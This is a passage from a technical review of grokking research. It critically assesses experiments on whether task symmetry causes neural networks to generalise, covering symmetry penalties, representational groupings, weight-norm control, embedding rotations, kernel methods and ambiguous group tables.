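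Estimates of intrinsic dimension are less suitable. A common method compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and infers the dimension from how the ratio varies between points. Kam and colleagues prove that the method fails if a finite group can move any point to any other without changing distances, because every point then has the same ratio. The perfectly symmetric Fourier embedding has this property. In a trained network for addition modulo 47, the method estimated a dimension of 68 for points in a 64-dimensional space.

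### Why an early signal is weak evidence

In the original version of the paper, Sivasankar reported that the units synchronised before the network generalised in all nine runs on modular addition, by an average of 1,722 steps, and called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. Truong cited this lead time as a finding before the paper was revised. The revised paper no longer relies on the addition results.

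A change that comes before generalisation may have nothing to do with the general solution. In the new experiments on multiplication and the six groups, 179 of 180 networks generalised, and all 179 memorised their training examples first. Anything that changes while a network fits its training set will therefore come before generalisation. On average, memorisation also preceded generalisation by more than synchronisation did. On S5, the units synchronised before the network had finished memorising in 10 of 20 runs.

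A useful signal should also appear earlier in runs that generalise earlier. Within each task, the time of synchronisation was only very weakly related to the time of generalisation, with a rank correlation of 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two varied more from run to run than the time of generalisation did. Adding the average gap to the time of synchronisation would therefore typically predict generalisation less accurately than just using the average time of generalisation.

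Sivasankar measured units in the first of the two transformer layers, which may also have been a poor place to look. In one earlier run on modular addition, removing these units reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component tested reduced it by at least 88. The synchronised units may have contributed little to the main computation.

The original paper also averaged the activity of multiplication networks over pairs with the same sum, although these networks were trained to compute the product. With this averaging, the signal appeared 10,000 steps after generalisation, which Sivasankar took as evidence that early synchronisation was specific to addition. The revision withdraws this conclusion. It also withdraws the causal claim, because the supporting experiment changed weight decay after the units had synchronised and never changed the synchronisation.

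## Testing whether symmetry causes generalisation

Observing ordinary training runs can't show whether symmetry causes generalisation or is a by-product of it. Several researchers have therefore made networks more symmetric and checked whether they generalise sooner. A convincing experiment needs a control intervention of equal strength. The symmetry intervention must also give the network little information about the held-out answers, because a network given those answers would generalise quickly regardless of how ordinary networks learn. The experiments below are roughly ordered by how well they meet these two requirements.

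### Penalising asymmetry

The simplest intervention adds a penalty for asymmetry to the loss. In 2023, Tan and Huang penalised the squared difference between the logits for (a, b) and (b, a) on modular addition, with a weight of 100, and training sped up. Hwang and Park penalise their own violation measures, with a weight of 1, and report faster generalisation in all three kinds of task. Their penalties also beat penalties that favour simple embeddings but use no information about the task. The gain was largest in a two-layer network that learned addition from 80% of the table without weight decay, where the penalties cut the time to generalise by up to two orders of magnitude.

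Hwang and Park conclude that symmetry plays a causal role. But they didn't test a false symmetry, for example by adding an equally strong penalty for giving different answers to (a, b) and (a + 1, b + 1). Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the symmetry being true.

A commutativity penalty can also act as extra training data. Once the network has fitted (a, b), the penalty pushes it towards the same answer for (b, a), even if that pair is held out. With 30% of the table in training, this supplies answers for just under 30% of the held-out pairs, so the network in effect trains on 51% of the table. With 80% in training, it supplies answers for 80% of the held-out pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that more training data shortens the delay before generalisation, so a fair comparison for the 30% case would train a network without the penalty on a random 51% of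 the table.

*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) tests this more directly by adding swapped pairs to the training data. For multiplication with 5,000 examples, the time to grok fell from 32,839 to 7,419 steps. For addition with 4,000 examples, it rose from 15,359 to 31,699. With 3,000 examples, the model grokked neither task, but its final accuracy on addition rose from 34% to 53%. Most of these step counts have a reported spread of zero, which suggests a single successful run, so the slowdown on addition could be due to chance.

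### What an associativity penalty gives away

An associativity penalty can reveal answers that are missing from the training set. Suppose a network is learning addition modulo 5, and its training set contains 0 + 1 = 1 but not 3 + 3. The program that computes the penalty picks x = 3, y = 2 and z = 1. If it uses the correct inner sums, x + y = 0 and y + z = 3, it penalises the network for giving different answers to 0 + 1 and 3 + 3. The network has already fitted 0 + 1 = 1, so it can avoid the penalty only by giving the correct answer to 3 + 3, which is also 1. This has the same effect as adding 3 + 3 = 1 to the training set.

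With this version of the penalty, one example of each of the five sums determines all 25 entries. The training set in Hwang and Park's addition task contains examples of every sum, so the penalty would in effect label the whole held-out set, and fast generalisation would be unsurprising.

The program could instead use the network's own answers as inner sums, so it wouldn't need to know the correct ones. Even then, the identity restricts the table severely. Gowers and Long note that an associative operation whose table is a Latin square must define a group. Suppose we impose both conditions on five symbols and give only two examples, 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 + 4 = 3.

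1. Any group of five elements has the structure of addition modulo 5. Adding copies of any element except the identity therefore produces all five elements.
2. The symbol 1 isn't the identity, because 1 + 1 would then be 1. So one copy of 1 gives 1, two copies give 2, and five copies give the identity. We still have to place 0, 3 and 4.
3. The symbol 4 isn't the identity, because 4 + 4 isn't 4. It isn't three copies of 1 either, because 4 + 4 would then be six copies, which is the same as one copy. So 4 must be four copies.
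4. This makes 4 + 4 eight copies, which is the same as three, so 3 is three copies. Only 0 is left, and it must be the identity.

| Rule imposed on addition modulo 5 | Correct sums the program needs | Fewest examples that settle all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | none | 15 |
| Associativity, correct inner sums | all the inner sums it uses | 5 |
| Associativity, the network's own inner sums, in a Latin square | none | 2 |

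The version in the last row needs the fewest examples but the longest chain of reasoning, which gradient descent may not find. A speed-up from that version would therefore be more informative than one from correct inner sums. Hwang and Park don't specify which inner sums they used.

Their other penalties differ in how much they reveal about the held-out answers. For the graph tasks, choosing the triples for the triangle equality requires the true distances. On the path of 64 points, any third point gives an equation linking a held-out distance to two others. With 80% of the pairs in training, the network has seen both of those distances for about 64% of the third points. There are 62 possible third points, so the penalty determines almost every held-out distance. For comparisons, they also sort the triples by true rank, but the additive rule for log-odds holds in any order. If swapping two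 people reverses the sign of the network's log-odds, the sorting reveals almost nothing. The speed-up on comparisons is therefore better evidence than the one on addition or graphs.

### Building in commutativity

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the architecture instead of the loss. One change fixed a transformer's attention to give every input token equal weight, which is meant to make the network ignore the order of the two numbers. Trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, these networks reached 100% test accuracy on every run without the usual delay. But treating a + b and b + a as the same also means that the training data effectively covers 51% of the table instead of 30%, and fixing the attention removes some of the network's capacity to memorise.

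Yildirim's other change scaled the hidden vectors to length 1 throughout the network and bounded the logits. This removed the delay on addition and multiplication. On S5, the constrained networks fitted their training examples, but none generalised within the training window. Yildirim attributes the difference between tasks to how well the constraint matches each task's symmetry.

The S5 result shows that the constraint doesn't speed up learning in general, but it is weaker evidence about symmetry, because the irreps of S5 can also consist of rotations and reflections, which preserve length. A sharper test would train a network with built-in commutativity on S5. Only 840 of the 14,400 input pairs commute. For the rest, the network would give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer and get at most one of them right, so its accuracy could not exceed 52.9%.

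### Grouping the hidden representations

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, avoids giving the network held-out answers. Howe sorted the training examples into groups and rewarded a one-layer transformer for representing the members of a group similarly. For each training example i, the transformer's last hidden vector passes through an extra matrix, and the program scales the result to length 1, giving z_i. The added loss for example i is the average, over the other members q of its group, of

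−ln( exp(z_i · z_q / 0.1) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / 0.1) )

The sum runs over all other training examples a. The loss is small if z_i is much more similar to the vectors in its own group than to the rest. Because each similarity is divided by 0.1, raising one from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies its term by e⁴, or about 55.

The task was addition modulo 97, with 30% of the table used for training and a limit of 50,000 epochs. Only the choice of groups varied. A second paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more groupings.

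| Examples in a group share | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| (no grouping) | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| The sum a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 at the strongest setting |
| The difference a − b | 14 of 15 | none |
| A random label | 0 of 20 | – |
| The tens band of a and of b | 1 of 15 | – |
| The same two numbers, swapped | 15 of 15 | 2.7 |

The random labels are a good control for the sums because the group sizes and the form of the loss are identical. The difference between 22 of 30 and 0 of 20 must therefore come from the content of the groups. Grouping by a − b also separates examples with the same answer, yet nearly all those runs generalised, which rules out the explanation that such separation always blocks generalisation.

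Howe proposes that a grouping permits generalisation if the network can build it from the periodic features that addition uses. Sums and differences both need the cosines and sines of a and b. Magnitude bands, such as 20 to 29, did about as badly as random labels, supposedly because they don't fit these features. But periodic features can express a band. At frequency 1, the numbers 20 to 29 lie next to each other on the circle, on an arc of about 33 degrees. The explanation therefore needs a subtler distinction than whether periodic features can express the grouping.

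Symmetry could also explain which groupings allowed generalisation. If we add the same number to both inputs, examples with equal sums still have equal sums, examples with equal differences still have equal differences, and swapped pairs are still swapped pairs. The same change splits up the bands and the random groups. So the three groupings that allowed reliable or frequent generalisation share a symmetry with the task, while the two that blocked it don't. Howe didn't design the experiments to separate this account from the one about features, and five groupings are too few to choose between them.

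The swapped pairs can be grouped without using the answers. Both members of each pair were already in the training set with the same label, and the grouping only trained the network to represent them alike. Unlike a commutativity penalty that covers held-out pairs, this added no facts about the table, so the 2.7-fold speed-up can't come from extra data.

But the control for this result is weaker. Only 31% of the training examples had their swapped partner in the training set, whereas the random labels put every example into a group of about 29. Random grouping might have blocked generalisation because it imposed many more demands. A better control would match examples at random into the same number of pairs as the swapped ones. Another would randomly pair examples with equal sums, to test whether swapped pairs help because of commutativity or simply because they have the same answer.

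Howe also varied when the grouping by sum applied. Using it for only the first 2,000 epochs gave a 2.7-fold speed-up, and all ten runs succeeded. The speed-up was 2.1-fold when the grouping applied from epoch 2,000 to 4,000, and 1.25-fold when it applied throughout, with two of ten runs failing in the latter case. So structure imposed early in training can influence a network long after the researcher removes it.

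These results don't show that ordinary networks generalise only after such groups form. All ten runs without any grouping generalised, a better record than with the correct sums. Howe also notes that the experiments use small networks on algorithmic tasks whose solutions are already known, that most conditions have only 3 to 15 runs, and that some blocked band runs had substantial test accuracy when they ran out of training time. The blocking may therefore be a very long delay.

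### Controlling the size of the weights

Grouping also changes the norm of the network's weights, which by itself affects the delay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues first measured the norm at which ordinary networks generalised. For a given task and weight decay, it varied by only 1–2% as they changed the amount of training data. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value. The networks still generalised, but the time they needed grew exponentially with the norm. In a small transformer without LayerNorm, raising the norm by 10% multiplied the time by about 4.5.

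Howe's grouping by sum raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, so Howe needed to control for the norm. Howe recorded the norm at each epoch of the grouped runs, then forced the norm in plain training to follow the same path, with the same starting weights and training examples. None of the 15 control runs generalised. The higher norm therefore can't explain why grouping sometimes helps, though it may explain why some runs stall.

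In Howe's first paper, grouping by sum while holding the norm at 45 made all ten runs generalise, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. In the second, adding the same norm control to the swapped pairs gave a 17-fold speed-up in five runs. But Howe also tried plain training at a range of fixed norms there, which was just as fast at the best value, around 45. The first paper's result had looked like a success for the grouping, and Howe calls the later finding a correction of emphasis.

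The grouping still made the network less sensitive to the choice of norm. Above the best value, each extra 10 units of norm slowed plain training by a factor of about 31 and grouped training by a factor of 1.22. But below a norm of about 35 to 40, plain training generalised within hundreds of epochs while the grouped runs stalled. Each point in this comparison comes from three runs.

A change that contains no information about the addition table can therefore shorten the delay as much as one that encodes the table's structure. This makes it harder to tell from a successful intervention what causes the ordinary delay. A network might be slow because its norm is too high, because it lacks useful structure, or because the two problems reinforce each other, and fixing either could help. Truong and colleagues intervened only on the norm and describe the link between falling norms and growing Fourier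 features as a correlation.

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) tried to separate the effect of the weights' norm from that of their direction. Truong paused pairs of networks before they generalised and combined the norm of one network's weight vector with the direction of the other's (the vector divided by its norm). In all 40 combinations, the final frequencies resembled those of the network that supplied the direction. Rotating the weights by the same angle in a random direction did not have this effect. Swapping norms moved the delay before generalisation only about 30% of the way towards the other network's.

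This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network whose weights have the same direction as another's is a rescaled copy of it. The result shows that networks' frequencies are largely fixed before they generalise, and that the norm affects when they generalise more than which frequencies they use. It doesn't show that symmetry causes them to generalise, because the direction contains everything about the weights except their overall size.

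### Restricting the embeddings

Jeong and colleagues produced the largest speed-up by using the projector for the standard irrep to confine an S5 network's embeddings and output weights to the 16-dimensional target subspace throughout training. The median time to reach 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 steps to 150. The networks generalised before they had fitted all their training examples, which took 220 steps.

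The result held up in further tests. Without weight decay, restricted networks generalised in 200 steps, while ordinary ones failed to generalise in 100,000. Networks whose weights were projected only once, before training, generalised in 240 to 270 steps. Across five training splits, the median for restricted networks stayed at 150 steps, while the median for ordinary networks ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000. The restriction also worked on all twelve groups tested. In the ten where ordinary networks generalised, it made training between 5 and about 1,000 times as fast.

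But the projector contains a lot of information about the answers. For the standard irrep, the entry for permutations x and y is (4/120)(m − 1), where m is the number of objects that x and y send to the same place. Computing all the entries requires products from the whole multiplication table, including the 60% that the network is not trained on. For addition, the projector of a faithful frequency places the numbers around a circle in the right order before training begins. The network still has to learn how to combine two positions, but it no longer has to learn the circular arrangement. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they use "oracle information" and present the method as a diagnosis, not as a practical way to speed up training.

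They also tried restricting the network to other subspaces.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |
| Coset basis | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
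| Completed coset basis | 17 | 100% | 100% |

These comparisons show that 16 dimensions aren't enough if they are the wrong ones. However, networks in the random subspace couldn't fit their training examples, so we can learn little from their failure about the delay between fitting and generalising.

The five-dimensional coset basis fails for a simpler reason than an incomplete irrep does. It records only which of five cosets a permutation belongs to, for instance where the permutation sends one particular object, so it can't distinguish the 24 permutations within each coset. Choosing the most common answer for each pair of cosets gets at most 240 of the 14,400 entries right, or 1.7%, which is exactly what the networks reached. The coset circuits described earlier track all five objects, so this failure isn't evidence against them. The test with half of the target subspace has a related weakness,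 because it applied the same half to both inputs, while the circuit with labelled places needs mirror-image parts.

### A better control at the start of training

A fairer comparison changes only the starting weights. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings towards the target subspace and then trained them freely. They used thirteen levels of alignment from 0.14 to 0.995, with five runs at each. As a control, they rotated the embeddings of other networks in the same way towards random 16-dimensional subspaces. All the control runs generalised, but higher alignment with a random subspace didn't make them generalise faster.

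For the real target, the generalisation time followed a formula that the researchers had chosen in advance as the one they expected:

time = t₀ + C × α^(−p)

Here α is the starting alignment. Fitting only the rotated runs gives t₀ = 447, C = 107 and p = 3.163.

| Starting alignment | Predicted steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.133 (ordinary networks) | 63,158 |
| 0.14 | about 54,200 |
| 0.3 | about 5,300 |
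| 0.5 | about 1,400 |
| 0.7 | about 780 |

The observed median for ordinary networks was 64,050, only 1.4% above the prediction. Jeong and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence from the starting-weight experiment. It suggests that ordinary networks lie on the same curve as rotated ones. But the prediction required little extrapolation, because the lowest rotated level was 0.14, close to the ordinary networks' 0.133.

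The formula also doesn't explain much about why some ordinary runs are slower than others. Their starting alignments typically differ from the average by about 0.002, which would change the predicted time by around 5%. But the slowest run took almost six times as long as the fastest, so something other than starting alignment must account for most of the variation. Jeong and colleagues caution that they haven't established the mechanism behind the formula, and that p ranges from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and training splits.

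### Taking the information away

Jeong and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, leaving the network only an unfaithful set of irreps. Their earlier theorem gives the highest accuracy any such network can reach. They tested 163 restricted configurations on seventeen groups and four tasks, including multiplication and conjugation. In 157 configurations, the irreps had a nontrivial kernel. The networks' final accuracies differed from the calculated levels by a relative 3.0% on average and a fifth at most. None exceeded the limit for its own test set.

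Some predictions matched the results exactly. When S5 networks kept only the trivial and sign irreps, all ten runs got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. When they kept only the trivial irrep, all ten got 75 right. The restriction gives all the answers in a coset the same score, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which answer it reports. A six-layer transformer also plateaued at 149, and randomly changing 30% of the training labels did not change the plateau.

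This is strong evidence that the researchers removed the information they meant to remove, but weak evidence about how ordinary networks learn, because the theorem applies to every possible network, including one that memorises or uses a different algorithm. Jeong and colleagues accept that this experiment tests the ceiling and not the claim that the delay is a search for the target subspace.

A more revealing version would remove only the standard irrep and leave the other faithful ones. The theorem would then allow perfect accuracy, and the time to generalise would show how much ordinary networks depend on the standard irrep, which they usually learn.

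### Rotating the embeddings during training

The experiment that comes closest to testing the cause of ordinary generalisation starts with an ordinary run. Jeong and colleagues trained twenty S5 networks normally for 5,000 steps, by which time they had memorised their training examples. They then made copies of each network and treated them differently:

| Change at step 5,000 | Median speed-up over twenty runs |
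|---|---|
| Rotate towards the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.7 | 2.40 |
| Rotate by the same angle towards a random subspace | 1.10 |
| Rotate towards a random subspace until alignment with it rises equally | 1.13 |
| Rotate away from the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.05 | 0.95 |

The rotation towards the target subspace beat the random rotation of the same angle in all twenty runs, by 36,310 steps on average. A change in norm can't explain the difference, because the rotations preserved the norm of each embedding matrix. The advantage remained when the researchers reset the optimiser's memory of earlier steps. Copies that continued without a rotation reproduced the original run exactly.

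This is good evidence that alignment affects when a network generalises. Jeong and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment is "a cause, not a symptom". The experiment supports that for the alignment they added. It is less clear whether the alignment that ordinary networks develop by themselves has the same effect, for two reasons.

First, high alignment wasn't enough for fast generalisation. The rotated networks had an alignment of 0.7 at step 5,000, already above the median of 0.545 at which ordinary networks generalised. Yet with a 2.40-fold speed-up, a typical run would still take until around step 27,000 to generalise. By the formula above, a network that *starts* at 0.7 needs only about 780 steps. The difference suggests that something else, perhaps the memorised solution or the state of the later layers, delays generalisation after memorisation.

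Second, removing alignment had little effect. Rotating the embeddings to reduce their alignment to 0.05, well below the untrained level of 0.133, delayed generalisation by only about 5%. The networks may have gained little alignment by step 5,000, but when the researchers repeated the test at step 30,000 on the eighteen runs that were not yet close to generalising, the median speed-up was 0.99, which is almost no delay. If the long wait before generalisation consists of alignment slowly accumulating in the embeddings, erasing it after 30,000 steps should make that wait much longer. The networks may have kept their progress in the later layers, which the rotation didn't touch, and used it to rebuild the embeddings quickly.

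A more direct test would train an ordinary network while preventing its alignment with every faithful irrep from rising above the untrained level. Unlike a complete restriction, this limit would leave the network enough information to solve the task, so a ceiling on accuracy would not determine the result in advance. The control would limit growth equally in random subspaces of the same sizes. If the network generalised much later than the control, that would be evidence that ordinary networks need the growth in alignment, not only that they benefit when a researcher supplies it.

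## When a task's symmetry does not decide the outcome

Rotating a network's embeddings leaves the task unchanged but changes when the network generalises. The training examples, learning method and optimiser can also vary without changing the task or its symmetries, and these choices can determine whether a model generalises at all.

### Training on everything except the diagonal

Tomàs and colleagues found a striking case with kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, has no neurons and uses no gradient descent. For addition modulo 61, it works as follows:

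1. Join the one-hot lists of the two numbers into one list of 122 entries.
2. Measure the similarity of two input pairs with a kernel. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−dᵀMd/2.5), where d is the difference between their lists and M is a 122 × 122 feature matrix. M starts as the identity matrix, so the similarity is 1 if both numbers match, 0.45 if one does and 0.20 if neither does.
3. Score each possible answer by a weighted sum of similarities to the training pairs, choosing weights that reproduce the training answers exactly.
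4. Calculate how strongly the scores respond to each input entry and each combination of two entries, averaged over the training pairs. The square root of the resulting matrix is the new M.
5. Return to step 2 with the new M.

When this method is trained on a random half of the table, it reaches 100% accuracy on the other half. Tomàs and colleagues then trained it on every pair except the 61 on the table's diagonal, which have the form (a, a), and it got all 61 wrong. When they moved one random training pair into the test set, accuracy rose to 98%.

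One pair was enough only for addition with the Gaussian kernel. The quadratic kernel, (xᵀMx′)² for two input lists x and x′, needed many more pairs. For multiplication, the held-out pairs were those that one of the task's other reflections leaves unchanged.

| Task and kernel | Random training pairs moved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 0, 1 | 0%, 98% |
| Addition, quadratic | 0, 100, 200 | 0%, 62%, 91% |
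| Multiplication, Gaussian | 0, 10, 20 | 0%, 13%, 98% |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 0, 100, 200 | 0%, 65%, 97% |

A smaller training set doesn't raise accuracy by itself. In a control modulo 53, Tomàs and colleagues moved pairs out of the training set together with their mirror images, (a, b) with (b, a), and accuracy stayed near zero however many they moved. This kept the training set symmetric. Moving random pairs has a different effect because it leaves their mirror images in the training set without partners.

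The same problem can arise away from the diagonal. Half of the 2p invariances of addition are reflections, which send (a, b) to (b − k, a + k). Exactly one reflection leaves a given pair (a, b) in place, the one with k = b − a. So if we hold out a single pair, the training set is symmetric under that reflection, and the model gets the held-out pair wrong even after training on the other 3,720. If we hold out two pairs, the model succeeds only if no reflection leaves both in place. For example, it would fail on (1, 1) and (2, 2), but not on (1, 1) and (1, 2).

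### What the feature matrix contains

M has stripes throughout after training on a random half of the table, but only two kinds of prominent stripe after training without the diagonal. One kind forms the identity matrix, which connects each input position to itself. The other forms the swap matrix, which connects each number's position in the first list to the same number's position in the second. If both have equal weight, the distance between (a, b) and (b, a) is zero and the model gives them the same answer. The model has learned commutativity, but this doesn't help it answer (a, a), because swapping the two inputs gives the same pair.

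Tomàs and colleagues leave a proof to future work. For this training set and a prime modulus, a short argument shows why M has this form:

1. Replace (a, b) with (ma + k, mb + k), where m is not zero. Different numbers remain different, so this maps the training set onto itself. It also turns each answer c into mc + 2k.
2. The method starts by treating all positions alike, so this renaming leaves M unchanged, both at the start and after every update.
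3. A suitable choice of m and k turns any two different numbers into any other two. Within each quarter of M, all the entries that connect different numbers must therefore be equal.

M can encode only whether two numbers are the same, so it can't encode any arithmetic. The same renamings explain why accuracy is 0% instead of the 1.6% expected from guessing. Multiplying both numbers in (0, 0) by m leaves the pair unchanged, but a suitable m turns any wrong answer into any other. All 60 wrong answers must therefore have the same score, so the correct answer, 0, ranks either first or last. It plausibly ranks last, because 0 is the only answer that never appears in the training examples with 0 as an input.

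This argument doesn't explain the whole experiment. Moving a mirrored couple into the test set also destroys nearly all of these renamings, but the model still fails. Why one unpaired example makes such a difference to the Gaussian kernel remains unexplained.

Tomàs and colleagues also tested the features in the opposite direction. For addition modulo 29, they started with the matrix learned without the diagonal and then trained on a random half of the table. The model got a held-out pair right exactly when its mirror image was in the training set, which implies an accuracy of just under 50%. They found the same pattern with the other 28 reflections, and with all 29 reflections of subtraction. So even an asymmetric training set didn't help a model that started with the wrong features.

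The starting features can also let a model generalize from a symmetric training set. When the researchers held out the pairs (a, a + 10) but started with the matrix for swapping, the model got all of them right, because their mirror images (a + 10, a) were in the training set. When they removed those mirror images as well, it got all of them wrong.

They ran these splits only on kernels, and they caution that other models may behave differently on the same data. The argument above suggests why neural networks might. A network starts with random weights, so renaming the numbers changes an individual network, even if it leaves the distribution over many random starts unchanged. The random weights might provide the asymmetry that the kernel lacks. A direct test would compare networks trained on everything except the diagonal with networks trained on everything except an equally large random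 set of pairs.

### Learners that are indifferent to names

Renaming the inputs or answers does not change how hard a task is for the kernel. This invariance is a property of the learner, and it covers many more renamings than the task's symmetries do. For addition modulo 3, there are 216 ways to rename the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers separately. Only 18 of these, the symmetries of the task, leave the addition table unchanged. The rest produce 11 other tables, which must be as hard as addition for any learner that is unaffected by names.

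Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, used this indifference to explain why networks fail to generalise early in training. While a wide network's weights have barely moved, it behaves approximately like a kernel method whose kernel depends on the random initial weights. The argument has three steps:

1. The method fixes its kernel before seeing any data. For given training inputs, it can therefore only combine a fixed collection of patterns, whatever the answers are.
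2. Because the method is indifferent to names, its expected error on addition equals its average error over all the renamed tables.
3. The renamed tables point in so many different directions that a small collection of patterns cannot fit most of them.

By the theorem, such a method needs a constant fraction of the whole table to achieve a much lower squared error than predicting zero everywhere. The paper doesn't specify the constant, but we can use its argument to calculate a bound for addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table in training. The 3,831 training pairs provide 3,831 × 113 = 432,903 patterns, one per pair and possible answer. Once we set aside a constant part, the renamed tables spread evenly over 112³ = 1,404,928 dimensions. The patterns can therefore capture at most 31% of the variation on average. Memorising the training examples already captures 30%. If the method fits the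 training examples exactly, its squared error on the held-out pairs is at least 98% of the error from giving every answer the same probability.

A large squared error does not prove that the method's answers are wrong. A predictor that scores the correct answer only slightly above the others has a large squared error but perfect accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a lower bound on classification error as an open problem.

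Indifference to names also doesn't prevent a neural network from learning. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from independent random weights has the same indifference throughout training, including after it leaves the kernel phase. The obstacle is indifference combined with a kernel fixed in advance. Tomàs and colleagues' method starts with such a kernel but then changes M in response to the data, so the bound no longer applies.

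Mohamadi and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for networks that have moved beyond the kernel phase. If a network with squared activations has a nearly maximal margin relative to its largest weight, it generalises from about p^(5/3) of the p² table entries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required fraction of the table therefore halves each time the modulus p grows eightfold. In Tian's later experiments, described in the section on training theories, it fell faster, roughly as (log p)/p.

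The experiments support the idea of two phases. The network's effective kernel changed little until the network fitted the training examples, then changed a great deal. Starting with much smaller weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy, apparently because the network had to leave the kernel phase before it could fit the training examples.

### At least one example per answer

A learner whose training does not depend on the names of the answers is subject to a much weaker limit, which also applies outside the kernel phase. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) give a lower bound of order p training examples for any such learner. They include Adam and gradient descent with momentum, provided that the output layer starts with independent random weights.

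This is because the learner cannot distinguish between answers that never occur in training, so it must be equally likely to predict each of them for any given input. With n training examples, at least p − n answers are missing. A short calculation then shows that expected accuracy over the whole table is at most (n + 1)/p. With 50 examples of addition modulo 113, the limit is 51/113, or about 45%.

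We saw earlier that one example determines the entire table if we assume two-sided symmetry. An ordinary network can't fill in the table from one example, because it has no built-in information about how the task's symmetry renames the answers. But this limit is far from explaining grokking, since the run at the start of the report had about 34 training examples for each answer.

Huang and Li also show that the activation function can determine whether a network handles a longer version of the same task. Their networks add m numbers modulo p and receive only a count of how often each number occurs. Networks with sine activations stayed almost perfectly accurate on sums far longer than those in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

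A simple case shows why a ReLU network must fail without bias terms. When the network gets three copies of 1 instead of two, all the inputs are 1.5 times as large. Every score then also grows by a factor of 1.5, so the ranking of the answers stays the same even though the correct answer changes from 2 to 3.

With sine activations and a bias, two hidden units are enough for every input length. For example, each number x can add 2πx/p to the input of both units. One unit computes the sine of the total, and the other uses its bias to shift the total by a quarter turn, which gives the cosine. The output layer scores each answer c by the cosine of 2π(S − c)/p, where S is the ordinary sum, so the correct remainder always scores highest. The two-sided symmetry doesn't permit this plain-number encoding, yet the network solves the task perfectly.

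### Two groups that fit the same examples

In the usual experiments, researchers pick one operation and hide part of its table. But sometimes the visible part fits the tables of two different groups. Both tables have full two-sided symmetry, so this property can't determine which one the network should follow.

Researchers have constructed such a case from two groups with 120 elements each, S5 and A5 × Z2. Each element can be written as an even permutation of five objects and a bit that is 0 or 1. In A5 × Z2, the permutations and the bits combine independently. S5 follows the same rule, except that a bit of 1 in the first element swaps two of the object labels in the second permutation. The two multiplication tables agree when the first bit is 0 (7,200 entries) and when it is 1 but the swap leaves the second permutation unchanged (720 entries). They therefore share 7,920 entries, or 55% of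 the table.

The researchers trained 100 networks on all the shared entries, changing only the random initial weights. About 4% learned S5, about 6% learned A5 × Z2, and about 90% fitted the training examples without fully learning either table. These percentages are too small to show whether training favors either group.

A larger experiment showed a clearer preference for S4. The researchers trained 10,000 networks on the entries shared by S4 and A4 × Z2, two groups with 24 elements each. About 6.5% of the networks learned S4, 0.5% learned A4 × Z2, and 93% learned neither.

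The networks that learned S4 tended to have smaller weights and lower training loss than those that learned A4 × Z2, which fits the idea that training prefers simpler solutions. But many networks that learned neither group also had small weights and low loss, and it isn't clear how to measure a group's simplicity in advance. One candidate is the sum of d^2.5 over the group's irreps, where d is the dimension of each irrep. This sum also appears in the formula for the maximum margin. It is 38.8 for S4 and 37.2 for A4 × Z2, so it would predict a slight preference for A4 × Z2, which the networks learned less often.

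Other pairs of groups gave different results. When the commutative group Z48 × Z2 and a noncommutative group shared 75% of their tables, networks learned only Z48 × Z2. When Z100 and Z50 × Z2 shared 51%, networks learned neither. In that case, some answers occurred more often than others in the training set, which may have contributed to the failure.

Despite the high failure rates, these networks did more than memorise individual examples. Networks trained on a random 60% of the entries shared by S5 and A5 × Z2 always got the remaining shared entries right. They had found a rule that worked wherever the two tables agreed, but it usually didn't extend to the rest of either table.

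Networks that had learned the full S5 table also didn't always keep it. The researchers first let networks learn S5 from a random part of its table, then continued training them on only the shared entries. About 7% of the networks partly lost the S5 solution while still answering all the shared entries correctly.

### Weight decay and batch size

The optimiser can also determine whether a network generalises. Hwang and Park's two-layer network learned modular addition without weight decay, but the five S5 networks that Jeong and colleagues trained without it failed to generalise in 100,000 steps. Their test accuracy never rose above 0.81%, slightly below chance. With weight decay, 16 of 20 networks generalised within the same number of steps.

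The two experiments differed in more than the group, so they don't establish that addition can do without weight decay and S5 can't. Hwang and Park trained their network on 80% of the table, while Jeong and colleagues used 40% and a different architecture. 100,000 steps may also be too few, since Power and colleagues' division network needed close to a million to generalise without weight decay. A fair comparison would vary the group and the training share separately and allow much longer runs.

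Jeong and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay on S5, with three runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Median step at which test accuracy reached 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 137,600 |
| 0.5 | 85,700 |
| 1 | 60,800 |
| 2 | 69,000 |

The delay more than doubled between the fastest and slowest weight decay settings, although the task and training split stayed the same. At every setting, networks whose embeddings started closer to the target subspace generalised sooner, and the strength of this relationship hardly changed. So weight decay seems to affect the speed of training without removing the advantage of a good starting point.

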